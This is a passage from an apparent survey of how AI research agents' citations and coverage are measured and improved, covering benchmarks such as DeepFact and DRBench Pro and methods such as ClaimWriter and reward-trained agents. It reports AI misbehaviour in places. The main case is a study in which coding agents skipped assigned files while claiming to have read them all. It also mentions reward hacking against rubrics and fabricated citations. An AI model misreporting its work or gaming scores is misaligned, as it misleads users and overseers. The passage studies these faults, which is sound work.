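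Missing claims can't explain the difference from DeepTRACE, because citation accuracy there is also a form of precision:

| Research agent | FACT, spring 2025 | DeepTRACE, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% |

OpenAI's scores are almost the same on both tests, so DeepTRACE isn't simply stricter than FACT by a fixed amount. The products changed between the two tests. FACT also used long research tasks, while more than half of DeepTRACE's questions were on debated issues.

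How each method forms its statements may also affect its results. FACT's judge extracts each statement together with its URL, so it can choose the text the citation was meant to support. DeepTRACE first splits the whole answer into statements, then looks for the citations in each one. Onweller and colleagues also apply citations to earlier uncited sentences, which may help explain their lower figures. Nobody has scored the same reports with all three methods, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes.

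Some low figures are rubric scores rather than shares of citations. Rao and colleagues note that the best system on *DRACO* reached only 65% for citation quality, but that benchmark grades reports against expert rubrics.

Scores from different years of the same benchmark may not be comparable either. In May 2026, because Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, Du and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.5 as the benchmark's official judge. They chose GPT-5.5 by comparing its ratings of whole reports with human ratings.

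### Checking the checkers

All these scores depend on a model's judgment, which researchers usually test against human labels. Agreement varies considerably. For DeepTRACE, the correlation between the judge and human annotators on 100 support decisions was 0.62, which would mean about 81% agreement if half the statements had support. For DEER, two people working separately agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.80), but they only had to compare a claim with the page it cited.

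People are much less reliable at judging whether a technical claim is right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The specialists had proposed the research questions themselves and knew they had to pass hidden tests in the work to receive full pay. They had to judge each claim against the wider scientific literature, not just its cited source, so *DeepFact* measures something closer to truth than to citation support.

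The hidden tests were 143 claims with known answers. The researchers made 120 of them by planting an error in a real sentence, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims whose sources clearly supported them. Working alone, the specialists got 87 of the 143 right (60.8%).

This low score suggests that specialists often miss an error in a plausible sentence, which is a problem for anyone who treats one expert's labels as the right answers. The score doesn't mean that specialists misjudge four in ten ordinary claims, because most of the test claims contained planted errors. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists had no reason to expect so many errors, since only 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported.

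Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which lets the labels change:

1. Specialists label each claim and give their reasons.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two sets of reasons and keeps the stronger one. In the main experiment, the specialists did this.
4. The researchers update the labels and only then score the agent against them.

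The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. Each round used a stronger agent. The published percentages match these counts for the first audit:

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
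| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

After the audit, the specialists were right on 115 claims (80%), compared with 104 (73%) for the agent, so they didn't simply copy it. When the agent challenged a correct label, they kept the label in 19 of 23 cases. They gained far more from its good challenges than they lost to its bad ones. However, the audit couldn't correct the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because it covered only disagreements. Only a later agent that finds new evidence can correct those.

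The procedure helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from auditing. No group of specialists rechecked their work without an agent, and some would probably have caught a few of their own mistakes. The agents also improved from round to round, so some of the later gains may be due to better agents.

The audits took less expert time than the original labeling. On the test set, the first round of labeling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audits together took 34.5%. The whole benchmark, with 944 claims, took more than 400 expert hours.

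Another problem is that DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, was scored against labels it had helped to set as the challenger in the last two rounds. With GPT-4.1 as its model, it agreed with 83.4% of the final labels, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the labels to a particular agent's style, and they plan new expert reviews to correct for this. DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims that it had no part in labeling, which makes it less likely that its lead comes only from having helped to set the labels.

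Four older fact-checking programs, which search the web and read only snippets, scored between 52.5% and 58.5% on the same test. About 59% of the test's claims had support, so a program that marked every claim as supported would have done as well or better. The older programs tended to reject a claim when they found no matching passage, but evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a paper.

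Reading whole documents costs more. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim. The two reports that people marked up for DEER averaged 364 claims, so checking every claim in a report of that length would cost about $420. Checking related claims in groups of 10 reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

FACT, DeepTRACE and DEER give scores only for AI systems. Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims, so these scores alone can't show whether an agent's citations are worse than a person's.

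### Figures from AI companies

AI companies publish their own figures on factual errors, but many of these don't measure whether citations support claims. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarized OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The prompts were designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers. The error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. If errors were independent, a report with 100 claims and an error rate of 0.8% per claim would have a 55% chance of containing at least one wrong claim.

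Google's main published test comes closer to measuring whether claims are supported. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports a grounding score of 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. VentureBeat explains that grounding here means basing a response on data supplied with the question, so the test leaves out finding sources on the web, which a research agent also has to do.

Some of Anthropic's tests give the model no sources. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model took three tests of factual accuracy without web search or other tools. Those tests measure what a model remembers and whether it admits what it doesn't know. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 still overstated more than half of its conclusions in Singha Roy and colleagues'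 test on AI research questions, so progress on one kind of error may be weak evidence of progress on another.

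## Measuring what evidence a report missed

An omission is harder to score than a false statement because someone first has to list what the report should have contained, and the score depends largely on that list. The invented four-day-week report scored 40% for coverage because it used two of five relevant sources. If whoever compiled the list had found only three sources, including the two the agent used, the same report would have scored 67%.

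A benchmark's reference set is the set of sources, facts or points that a report should include. Nobody can list everything relevant to an open question, so benchmark designers either choose questions that have a complete answer or accept an incomplete reference set.

### Complete answer lists

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions with answers that people can verify, and many of the answers are lists. One question asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Annotators wrote the questions and answers. Three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the answer, and the team compared the results, corrected mistakes and removed ambiguous questions.

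The main score combines precision $P$, the share of listed items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct items that the agent listed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose exactly five trials meet the conditions in a question. An agent that lists four trials, three of them correct, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 score of 67%. One that lists 20 trials, including all five correct ones, has perfect recall but an F1 score of only 40%.

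These are results for four of the ten systems tested, as of January 2026. The share of answers with missing items follows by subtraction from the other categories:

| System | Exactly right | Some correct items missing | Complete, but with wrong items added | Nothing correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
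| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5 |

All four systems left items out more often than they added extra items to a complete list. The method works because the reviewers could confirm that each list was complete. They couldn't confirm this for a question such as whether a four-day week reduces sick leave, because people can reasonably disagree about which evidence matters.

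### Points from expert reports

For open questions, designers usually rely on experts to decide what matters. DeepResearch Bench II takes its rubrics from expert reports. The benchmark has 132 tasks and 9,430 separate points, or about 71 per task, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which uses it to test another agent. Software extracted and checked the points, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. Some of the points concern analysis and presentation, so only the information recall score measures coverage.

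A single report reflects one expert's interests and can have gaps. *RubricAtlas* (2026) therefore looks for requirements that recur across expert reports of the same type. If most evaluations of workplace trials compare absences with those in a control group, an agent's evaluation should probably do so too. But recurring requirements are general, so they may not include an unusual fact that changes the conclusion about a particular trial.

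Other benchmarks check reports against lists of points written for each question. LiveResearchBench and *DRACO* work this way, and *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for just over 100 questions. ResearchQA covers far more questions in much less detail, with 21,400 questions and about 7.5 points for each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Many of the points come from published survey and review papers, but others come from a language model's knowledge, which may have the same gaps as an agent's.

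### Maps of a topic

A flat list treats a report that covers ten aspects of a topic briefly the same as one that covers two in detail. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, separate breadth from depth by arranging the points in a tree:

1. Start with a Wikipedia article and follow its links for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep.
2. Have Claude select ten branches that fit together and write a research question about them, without giving away the pages behind it.
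3. Turn each link into a point, such as the fact that the game *Rogue* inspired the later game *Hack*.
4. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the report covers each point.

The benchmark has 144 questions with an average of 306 points each. Let $x$ be 1 if the report covers a point and 0 if it doesn't. For a point with others below it, the scores are

$$B = 0.6x + 0.4\,\bar{B} \qquad D = 0.25x + 0.75\,d\,(0.75 + 0.25x)$$

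where $\bar{B}$ is the average breadth of the points directly below, and $d$ is an average of their depths that gives the best-covered ones more weight. A point with nothing below it simply scores $x$ on both.

Suppose the council pilot is a point, and its effect on sick leave and the type of staff are two points below it. A report that covers the pilot and the effect but not the type of staff gets a breadth of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The better-covered of the two lower points has twice the weight of the other, so $d$ is 2/3 and the depth is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 2/3 = 0.75$. Once the ten branches are combined, the overall score is $\sqrt{\text{breadth} \times \text{depth}}$.

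The tree seems to help. On 72 reports, the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with expert ratings, compared with 0.60 for the plain share of points covered.

In *Super Research*, Dong, You and colleagues (2026) built a similar map for each of 300 difficult questions. AI agents gathered the material, sometimes using more than 100 searches and 1,000 web pages, and experts edited it into a graph that links facts to insights and overall conclusions. The experts could correct what the agents found, but the graph may still lack evidence that agents tend to miss.

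OpenAI's o3 Deep Research took all five of these tests:

| Benchmark | Reference set | o3 Deep Research | Highest score | Highest-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveResearchBench | Checklists | 85.0 | 86.3 | Grok-4 Deep Research |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | Answer lists | 66.5 | 81.9 | Gemini Deep Research |
| DRBench Pro | Wikipedia links | 49.5 | 57.0 | Claude Opus 5 |
| DeepResearch Bench II (information recall) | Expert reports | 40.0 | 40.0 | o3 Deep Research |
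| Super Research | Graphs built by agents and experts | 23.4 | 33.2 | Gemini Deep Research |

The figures for LiveResearchBench and DeepResearch Bench II come from a selection of earlier results that Huang and colleagues reprint, so other agents may have scored higher. The DRBench Pro results cover the newest models. Grok 4.5 came second with 51.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 45.5.

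One product's coverage scores range from 23 to 85, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the reference set. Agents' rankings also vary between benchmarks. Google's agent beat o3 Deep Research by almost ten points on Super Research but trailed it by nine on LiveResearchBench, although the versions tested may have differed.

Scores also depend on which model builds the reference set. Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of their cases from the same starting articles, with new questions and points. The four agents they retested scored 12 to 18 points lower than before. Claude Opus 5 stayed in first place, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude Opus 5 may have gained a little because another Claude model built the original benchmark, though ten cases are too few to be sure.

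### Frozen collections and systematic reviews

On the open web, an agent may miss a source because the page was down or the search engine ranked it too low. When agents search a fixed collection of documents instead, researchers know that every relevant document was available, and agents can't find the benchmark's answers online. BrowseComp-Plus (a version of the BrowseComp test) and *ScholarCatalyst* both pair their questions with a fixed collection and known relevant documents.

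*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses a smaller collection, built from 63 recent papers on machine learning and language technology and everything they cite, 1,062 documents in total. The agent receives a paper's title and abstract as its question and should cite the same papers that the original authors did, 17.7 on average. But authors also cite papers out of habit or courtesy, and another team writing on the same topic would have cited different papers. A collection this small is also much easier to search than the web.

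A frozen collection can favor agents that search it. In DRBench Pro, Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9 when it could search only a saved copy of Wikipedia and 36.5 with its own web search. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two setups explore a topic. A simpler explanation is that the points the benchmark checks for came from Wikipedia, so an agent limited to Wikipedia was searching the source that contained them.

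The researchers also used the saved copy to compare what agents retrieved with what they wrote. Across seven models and 24 questions, the reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the points that the retrieved material fully covered. Qwen3.8 Max fully covered 65.6% of such points in its reports, and Qwen3.7 Plus fully covered 36.4%. Agents were more likely to drop points further from the main topic, and leaving some of those out may have been good editing.

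Systematic reviews could provide a stricter reference set. A systematic review tries to find every study on a narrow question, and it reports how the reviewers searched and which studies they included. A test could give an agent the review's question and inclusion criteria, then count how many of the included studies it finds. TaxoBench and ReportBench are looser versions of this approach. TaxoBench uses the papers that experts cited on a topic, and Huang and colleagues describe ReportBench as measuring how much of a survey's literature an agent recovers.

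Systematic reviews would also have problems as a test. Reviewers miss studies too, and if an agent found a study published after their search, it would look like a mistake. An agent with web access might also find the review and copy its list of studies, so the test would have to block the review and any other pages that reproduce the list.

### Detecting a deleted fact

A coverage score should fall when a report loses a relevant fact and rise when it gains one. Dong and colleagues tested this on 120 reports. A model rewrote each report to remove or add one to three facts, changing as little else as possible. The score based on their graph moved in the right direction in 57–80% of cases. A language model's rating from 0 to 10, made without the graph, did so in only 15–22%.

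The test favored the graph, because the added facts came from it. The plain judge had to notice a small change in a long report without knowing which facts to look for. The results are good evidence that small omissions barely affect a general rating of comprehensiveness, but not that the graph could be used to detect the omission of a fact it doesn't contain, such as the existence of a council pilot that neither the agents nor the experts found.

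Even with that advantage, the graph score failed to respond correctly to 20–43% of the changes. The editing may be part of the reason, because the instruction for removing facts didn't name the ones to remove, and the model may have deleted some that weren't in the graph. On coverage, the graph score also varied slightly more between judge models than the plain rating did (4.4% of the scale compared with 3.9%), but it varied less on the other measures.

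### Fixed checklists and agreement between judges

A reference set is especially hard to build for a question that nobody has answered. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions, such as whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. For each question, a model drafts a list of five to eight points, and every judge uses the same list. The points can require an answer to mention a fact, state an uncertainty, back a claim with a real source or avoid a particular error. For example, an answer to the Alzheimer's question has to state that no such therapy has entered an Alzheimer's trial.

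Each point has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. The judge gives it a value $v_i$ of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum w_i v_i}{\sum w_i}$$

Suppose a checklist for a report on the four-day week has four points. The report mentions the council pilot (weight 3, met), partly acknowledges the lack of long-term results (weight 2, half credit), cites no trial reports (weight 2, not met) and avoids calling the effect proven (weight 1, met). The score is $(3 + 1 + 0 + 1)/8 \approx 0.63$. The benchmark counts 0.5 or more as a pass, so this report would pass even though it cites no trial reports.

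Agreement between judges, measured as a rank correlation, was 0.35 when they scored answers on general qualities and 0.82 when they used fixed checklists. The gain may come from using specific points as well as from fixing them in advance. All the judges were language models, and Jeong leaves the comparison with medical experts to later work.

Two judges could also agree perfectly on a checklist that omits the most important trial. The model that drafted the checklist points was given a model-written answer as background, and Jeong estimates that about 74% of the citations in those answers didn't support their claims. Jeong never used the answers as a target, but some of their errors may still have entered the checklists.

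On the 657 hardest questions, GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% and Gemini 3 Pro passed 37.4%. Without search tools, GPT-5.5 passed 60.8%, and the difference between its two scores could be due to chance. A model can evidently meet many of the points from memory, so a high score is weak evidence that it found the relevant research.

Jeong also checked 4,863 citations from three open-weight models and found that only 0.7% didn't lead to a real record. Of the citations that did, one judge model found that 15.9% didn't support the claim, and another found 10.6%.

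### Good omissions, old lists and padding

A good report may leave out a listed point because it isn't important enough. One DRBench Pro question asks for an account of the temperance movement that doesn't simply list every organization and figure involved, yet a typical question in the benchmark has about 300 points. On a question about the origins of roguelikes, a type of computer game with randomly generated dungeons, one point o3 Deep Research missed was that some later versions of *Hack* used graphical tiles, a detail whose absence few readers would notice. Four-fifths of the points in the benchmark are three links away from the main topic. The tree reduces their influence on the score, but 100% still isn't a sensible target, and a score of 57% may be better than it seems.

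Reference sets also go out of date. If a large new trial of the four-day week appeared next month, a report that covered it properly would get no credit for it under an older checklist, and might lose points for cutting something else to make room. Gupta and colleagues limit the problem by tying questions to particular dates and sources, but pages still change or disappear, so someone has to review the answers regularly. For OpenBioRQ, a single new trial could solve an unsolved question and make the correct answer look overconfident.

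If a score credits each listed point and doesn't penalize irrelevant material, writing more may be the easiest way to raise it. DeepSearchQA guards against this by counting wrong items. DRBench Pro has no such penalty, but longer reports didn't always score higher on it. Perplexity's research agent averaged almost 9,000 words and scored 46.1, while Grok 4.5 averaged about 1,700 and scored 51.0.

Huang and colleagues also asked seven models for reports of about 1,200 words on 24 of the questions. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by almost half, and its score fell 5.8 points to 43.3. Gemma 4 wrote 61% more and gained 1.9 points, whereas Qwen3.7 Plus wrote 32% more and lost 2.4. Length isn't the main reason these models' scores differ. However, none of these reports was padded to raise its score, which a system trained to maximize coverage might learn to do.

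### Whether coverage comes at the expense of support

Deleting the unsupported claims from the invented report left its coverage unchanged, but in a real report, deleting such claims can remove the only mention of a relevant source. Chaganti's July 2026 study measured both effects in an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop.

The agent wrote either from papers it had retrieved or from the relevant papers, which Chaganti supplied. It saw between 400 and 1,500 characters of each one. The combined score, which Chaganti calls trustworthy coverage, is

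$$\text{share of cited claims with support} \times \text{share of relevant papers cited}$$

An agent therefore can't do well by supporting its claims with the wrong papers, or by citing the right papers for claims they don't support. These are the averages over 63 tasks:

| Papers the agent worked from | Characters shown per paper | Cited claims with support | Relevant papers cited | Combined score |
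|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 44.6% | 40.3% | 0.179 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 58.1% | 39.6% | 0.222 |
| Supplied | 400 | 36.7% | 62.5% | 0.225 |
| Supplied | 1,500 | 58.0% | 60.4% | 0.328 |

Chaganti attributes the limit on support to how much of each paper the model is given while writing, and the limit on coverage to retrieval. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. Giving the model more text raised support by 13 to 21 points and hardly changed coverage, the share of relevant papers cited. Support rose by a similar amount when scored with a second judge model. However, the longer extracts also extended further past the abstract, so the gain may depend on which part of a paper the model is given as well as how much.

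Retrieval was the main limit on coverage when the agent did its own searching. It found 43.2% of the relevant papers and cited 91–93% of those, so it cited about 40% of the relevant papers overall. But when it had all the relevant papers, it still cited only about 60%. Better retrieval would therefore improve coverage, but the agent would then leave out more of the papers it had found when writing the report.

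The results don't support Chaganti's further conclusion that retrieval is the only way left to raise the combined score. With retrieved papers, the score rose from 0.179 to 0.222 when the model saw more text, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If every cited claim had support, the score would reach about 0.40 with no improvement in retrieval, which is higher than the 0.328 the agent achieved with all the relevant papers supplied.

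A trade-off did appear when Chaganti tried to repair finished drafts. These were shorter reports, so the figures aren't comparable with those above:

| Version | Cited claims with support | Relevant papers cited | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 43.7% | 38.5% | 0.168 |
| Unsupported claims removed | 68.9% | 26.7% | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9% | 29.9% | 0.197 |
| Citations reassigned | 67.2% | 27.5% | 0.185 |

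Each repair raised support by more than 20 points but lowered coverage by 9 to 12 points. Chaganti writes that no repair beat the original draft on the combined score, but the paper's table shows small gains for all three. Chaganti reports no significance test for those gains, so they could be due to chance. In this agent, at least, giving the model more to read before it wrote improved support without the loss of coverage that came with correcting the report afterwards.

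The combined score also ignores claims without citations. In the main experiment, between 51% and 64% of the sentences had no citations. An agent could therefore improve its support figure by keeping its weakest claims but removing their citations.

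## Ways to make agents ground and check their claims

In Chaganti's tests, repairing finished drafts cost the agent coverage, while giving it more to read before it wrote hardly did. A method's effect may therefore depend on when it acts. These are the main options:

| When | Method | Tests so far | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| During writing | Draft from a list of claims tied to their sources | In place of the usual writer in three research agents | A model has to extract facts from the sources first |
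| During writing | Choose quotations, then write from them | On summaries and long answers | An extra selection step |
| During writing | Accept a citation only if the search record contains its source | As a way to remember useful sources, not as a check on reports | Almost nothing, since ordinary software can do it |
| During training | Reward supported citations and coverage | Mostly on small open models | A judge model has to score every trial answer |
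| After writing | Check each claim, then revise | Separate tests of checking and of revising | From a fraction of a cent to over a dollar per claim, plus a new draft |
| For the reader | Record how each claim follows from its evidence, and time the audit | A constructed example, and a related system on three research projects | Keeping the records, and experts' time |

Other methods each target a single fault. They include sufficiency gates during the search, link checkers, and raw snippets in place of researchers' notes. Singha Roy and colleagues used another, giving their models full documents with calibration instructions.

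### Writing from source-linked claims

Models often make unsupported claims even when told to stick to the evidence. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), Gemini, Llama and Qwen models wrote reports on data from Android phones, with instructions to use only the supplied evidence and cite it. The evidence supported 416 of 547 claims (76%) in a public test case, but only 8 of 48 (17%) in a case based on a physical phone. The six reports are too few to rank the models.

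ClaimWriter changes what the writer works from. In most systems, a model writes prose from notes and has to work out which citation belongs to which sentence. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, splits the job into three steps:

1. Extract facts from the sources, keeping each fact linked to its source.
2. Make an outline from the user's question and assign the facts to its sections.
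3. Draft each section from the linked claims.

In the four-day-week example, the list might contain "sick days fell by 4% among office staff in the council pilot", with a link to the council's evaluation. The outline would place it in the section on results. The writer would see the claim and its source together, so it would be less likely to attribute the 4% to another trial. But the extraction step can lose a qualifier.

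Wu also built an audit tool, ClaimProbe, which breaks a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, the state of the citations, and necessary-fact recall, the share of facts needed for a good answer that appear in the report. Using it, Wu found that strong research agents could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stayed stable.

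In August 2026, Wu reported tests in which ClaimWriter replaced the writers in three existing research agents. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed largely the same. With gains of that size, an agent that fabricated 10% of its claims and included half of the necessary facts would instead fabricate 2–4% and include 60–85%.

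Wu changed only the writer, so better searching can't explain the gains, which are good evidence that agents could use much more of what they already retrieve. Unlike Chaganti's repairs, ClaimWriter improved coverage as well as support. But ClaimProbe compares reports with retrieved evidence, so it can't detect a council pilot that the search never found. The same researcher designed the writer and the audit, and both treat a report as a list of claims, so a test with an independent measure would be useful.

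Some systems control a claim's wording as well as its source. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes claim-locked reporting, a method for writing up statistical analyses. Before writing starts, software builds a ledger of claims. A claim enters the ledger only if every pointer to its evidence leads to a real stage of the analysis. The entry fixes the numbers, the direction of the effect, how strongly the writer may state the claim, and which phrases the writer may not use.

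In one entry, an analysis starts with 10,041 statistical connections and keeps only 8 after adjusting for body mass index. The entry requires cautious language and forbids "independent obesity effect". An entry for the four-day week could similarly allow "sick leave fell at two software firms" and forbid "a four-day week reduces sick leave". This directly guards against smoothing if the permitted strength is right. Software can look up a number in the output of a statistical program, but a model would have to judge how strong a claim the evidence on a web page supports.

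Designers also have to decide what happens to a claim that fails a check. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates studies of clinical data, uses a gate that admits factual claims with an evidence certificate. It counts claims without evidence separately from claims that overstate their evidence. *ASTRA* (2026), which writes fault reports for telecoms engineers, keeps a failed claim but marks it as unverified so the writer can treat it cautiously. Marking seems better when a claim might overturn the conclusion. For example, if the agent has only a snippet suggesting that sick leave didn't fall in the council pilot, a strict gate would remove the main reason to doubt the report.

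### Quotations, exact passages and search records

An agent can also choose its evidence before it writes. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Attribute First, then Generate*. Their model selects passages from the sources, plans which ones each sentence will use, and then writes the sentences one at a time, with the selected passages as citations. On summaries of several documents and on long answers, the citations were shorter than those from other methods and at least about as accurate, and people needed less time to check the text.

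When an agent takes notes as quotations, it keeps the source's wording until it writes its own sentence, so a qualifier such as "among office staff" is less likely to be lost than in a paraphrased note. But the agent can still miss a qualifier that appears two paragraphs after the quoted passage.

A model that types out a quotation can get the words wrong. Anthropic's citation feature for developers, released in January 2025, avoids this by splitting the supplied documents into sentences and having the model point to the ones it relies on. Software then copies those sentences from the document. The quotation is always real, although it may not support the claim. Anthropic reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most developers' own methods, but this was an internal test.

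The main benefit of showing the source passage beside each claim is probably for the reader. If the report gives the fall in sick days as a third and the passage gives it as 4%, the reader can spot the mistake in seconds. Few people would check the figure if they had only a link to a 60-page evaluation.

A cheaper rule checks only whether the agent retrieved the source at all. In Romero and Karypis (2026), in *Wayfinder*, the agent searches a user's chats, emails and other collections, and software accepts a citation only if the document's identifier appears in the output of one of the agent's tools. If $I$ is the set of documents the agent cites and $D$ the set its tools returned, the accepted citations are

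$$C = I \cap D$$

Unlike a link checker, this would block an invented web address without requesting the page. It wouldn't block a real page that the agent cites for the wrong claim, and it would accept a page that the agent saw only as a snippet. A stricter version could require the agent to have opened the page.

Wayfinder uses the accepted citations to record which collections contain useful information, so its tests don't measure how much the rule would improve a report. They do show that the rule doesn't guarantee a citation comes from a relevant collection. On average, only 71–73% of the collections behind the accepted citations held documents relevant to the question. The other citations came from real search results, but in collections without relevant documents.

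The rule relies on the search record because an agent's own account of its work may be false. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 coding agents to review collections of code or text documents, then compared their reports with the records of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open all the assigned files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. A research agent's statement that "I reviewed all the available trials" should likewise be checked against its search record.

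OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is evidence that a system designed to answer from retrieved sources can cite well. It searches a collection of 45 million open-access scientific papers and drafts an answer from the passages it finds. It then critiques the draft, searches for missing information, revises, and checks that statements needing a citation have one. Its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, made up 78–90% of its citations when asked to cite recent papers without such a collection.

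Experts also compared OpenScholar's answers with those written by other experts, and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when it ran on an 8-billion-parameter model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. The result may not carry over to the open web, because every source in OpenScholar's collection is a scientific paper with a known title and text. The system never has to handle paywalled pages, press releases or multiple websites that copy the same forum post.

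### Training agents to cite and cover more

All of these methods leave the model as it is. Training can change how the model itself writes, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same question, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. In the version that Romero and Karypis use to train Wayfinder, answer $i$ receives the weight

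$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the answers to that question. Suppose four reports on the four-day week get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best report gets a weight of about 1.3 and the worst about −1.3, so the model learns to write more like the first and less like the second. The outcome depends entirely on what the reward measures.

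Rewards for citations can be based on the usual citation scores. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave separate rewards for a correct answer, for sentences that their citations support, and for citations that contribute to that support. On questions from the ALCE benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now old, but the result showed that training can make up for a large difference in size.

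A reward for coverage can use a weighted checklist like those in OpenBioRQ, with negative weights for faults. If point $i$ has weight $w_i$ and score $s_i$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum w_i s_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for mentioning the council pilot, 2 for stating how long the trials lasted, and −2 for calling the effect proven. A report that mentions the pilot, partly states how long the trials lasted, and calls the effect proven gets $(3 + 1 - 2)/5 = 0.4$. Without the overstatement, it would get 0.8.

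DR Tulu, an open 8-billion-parameter research agent from 2025, was trained with rubrics that changed during training. A model compared the agent's current answers and added criteria that separated good answers from bad ones, including criteria that penalized new faults. Its developers chose this design because an agent can learn to satisfy a fixed rubric without writing better reports, a problem known as reward hacking.

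An agent rewarded for its citations could earn the reward by deleting bad citations or unsupported claims, which are also ways to inflate citation scores. Adding a reward for coverage discourages deletion, but only of evidence that the rubric lists.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) independently compared the first drafts of several research agents, including DR Tulu, on three sets of questions. The cited sources supported 63–79% of DR Tulu's cited claims, almost the same as the 64–80% for OpenAI's o4-mini deep research. When uncited claims were included, 46–62% of DR Tulu's claims were supported, compared with 29–41% for OpenAI's agent. These figures describe the finished agents, so they don't show how much of DR Tulu's performance comes from its rewards.

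However, in Singha Roy and colleagues' test, DR Tulu overstated its conclusions more than twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect this if training rewarded reports for containing the right points and rarely penalized them for stating those points too strongly. But it doesn't prove reward hacking, because a smaller model may simply be worse at weighing evidence.

The judge makes training more expensive but adds nothing to the price of each report written afterward. If the model writes eight trial reports per question, each with 60 cited claims, the judge has to make 480 checks per question. Those checks would cost about $1.70 at the price Han and colleagues paid to check claims against whole pages. Training on 5,000 questions would then cost more than $8,000 in citation checks, not counting the searches and the training itself.

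### Checking a finished report

Developers can also check a report after it is written, without changing the model that writes it. In a verify-and-revise loop, software splits the report into claims, a verifier compares each claim with the evidence, and a model corrects or removes the claims that fail. The loop may run several times. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), designed for financial companies, describes the checking part of such a loop. For example, it splits a sentence about a company's revenue and net income into two claims, then marks each one as supported, flags it for review or blocks it. It checks numbers more strictly, comparing their value, unit and scale with the source.

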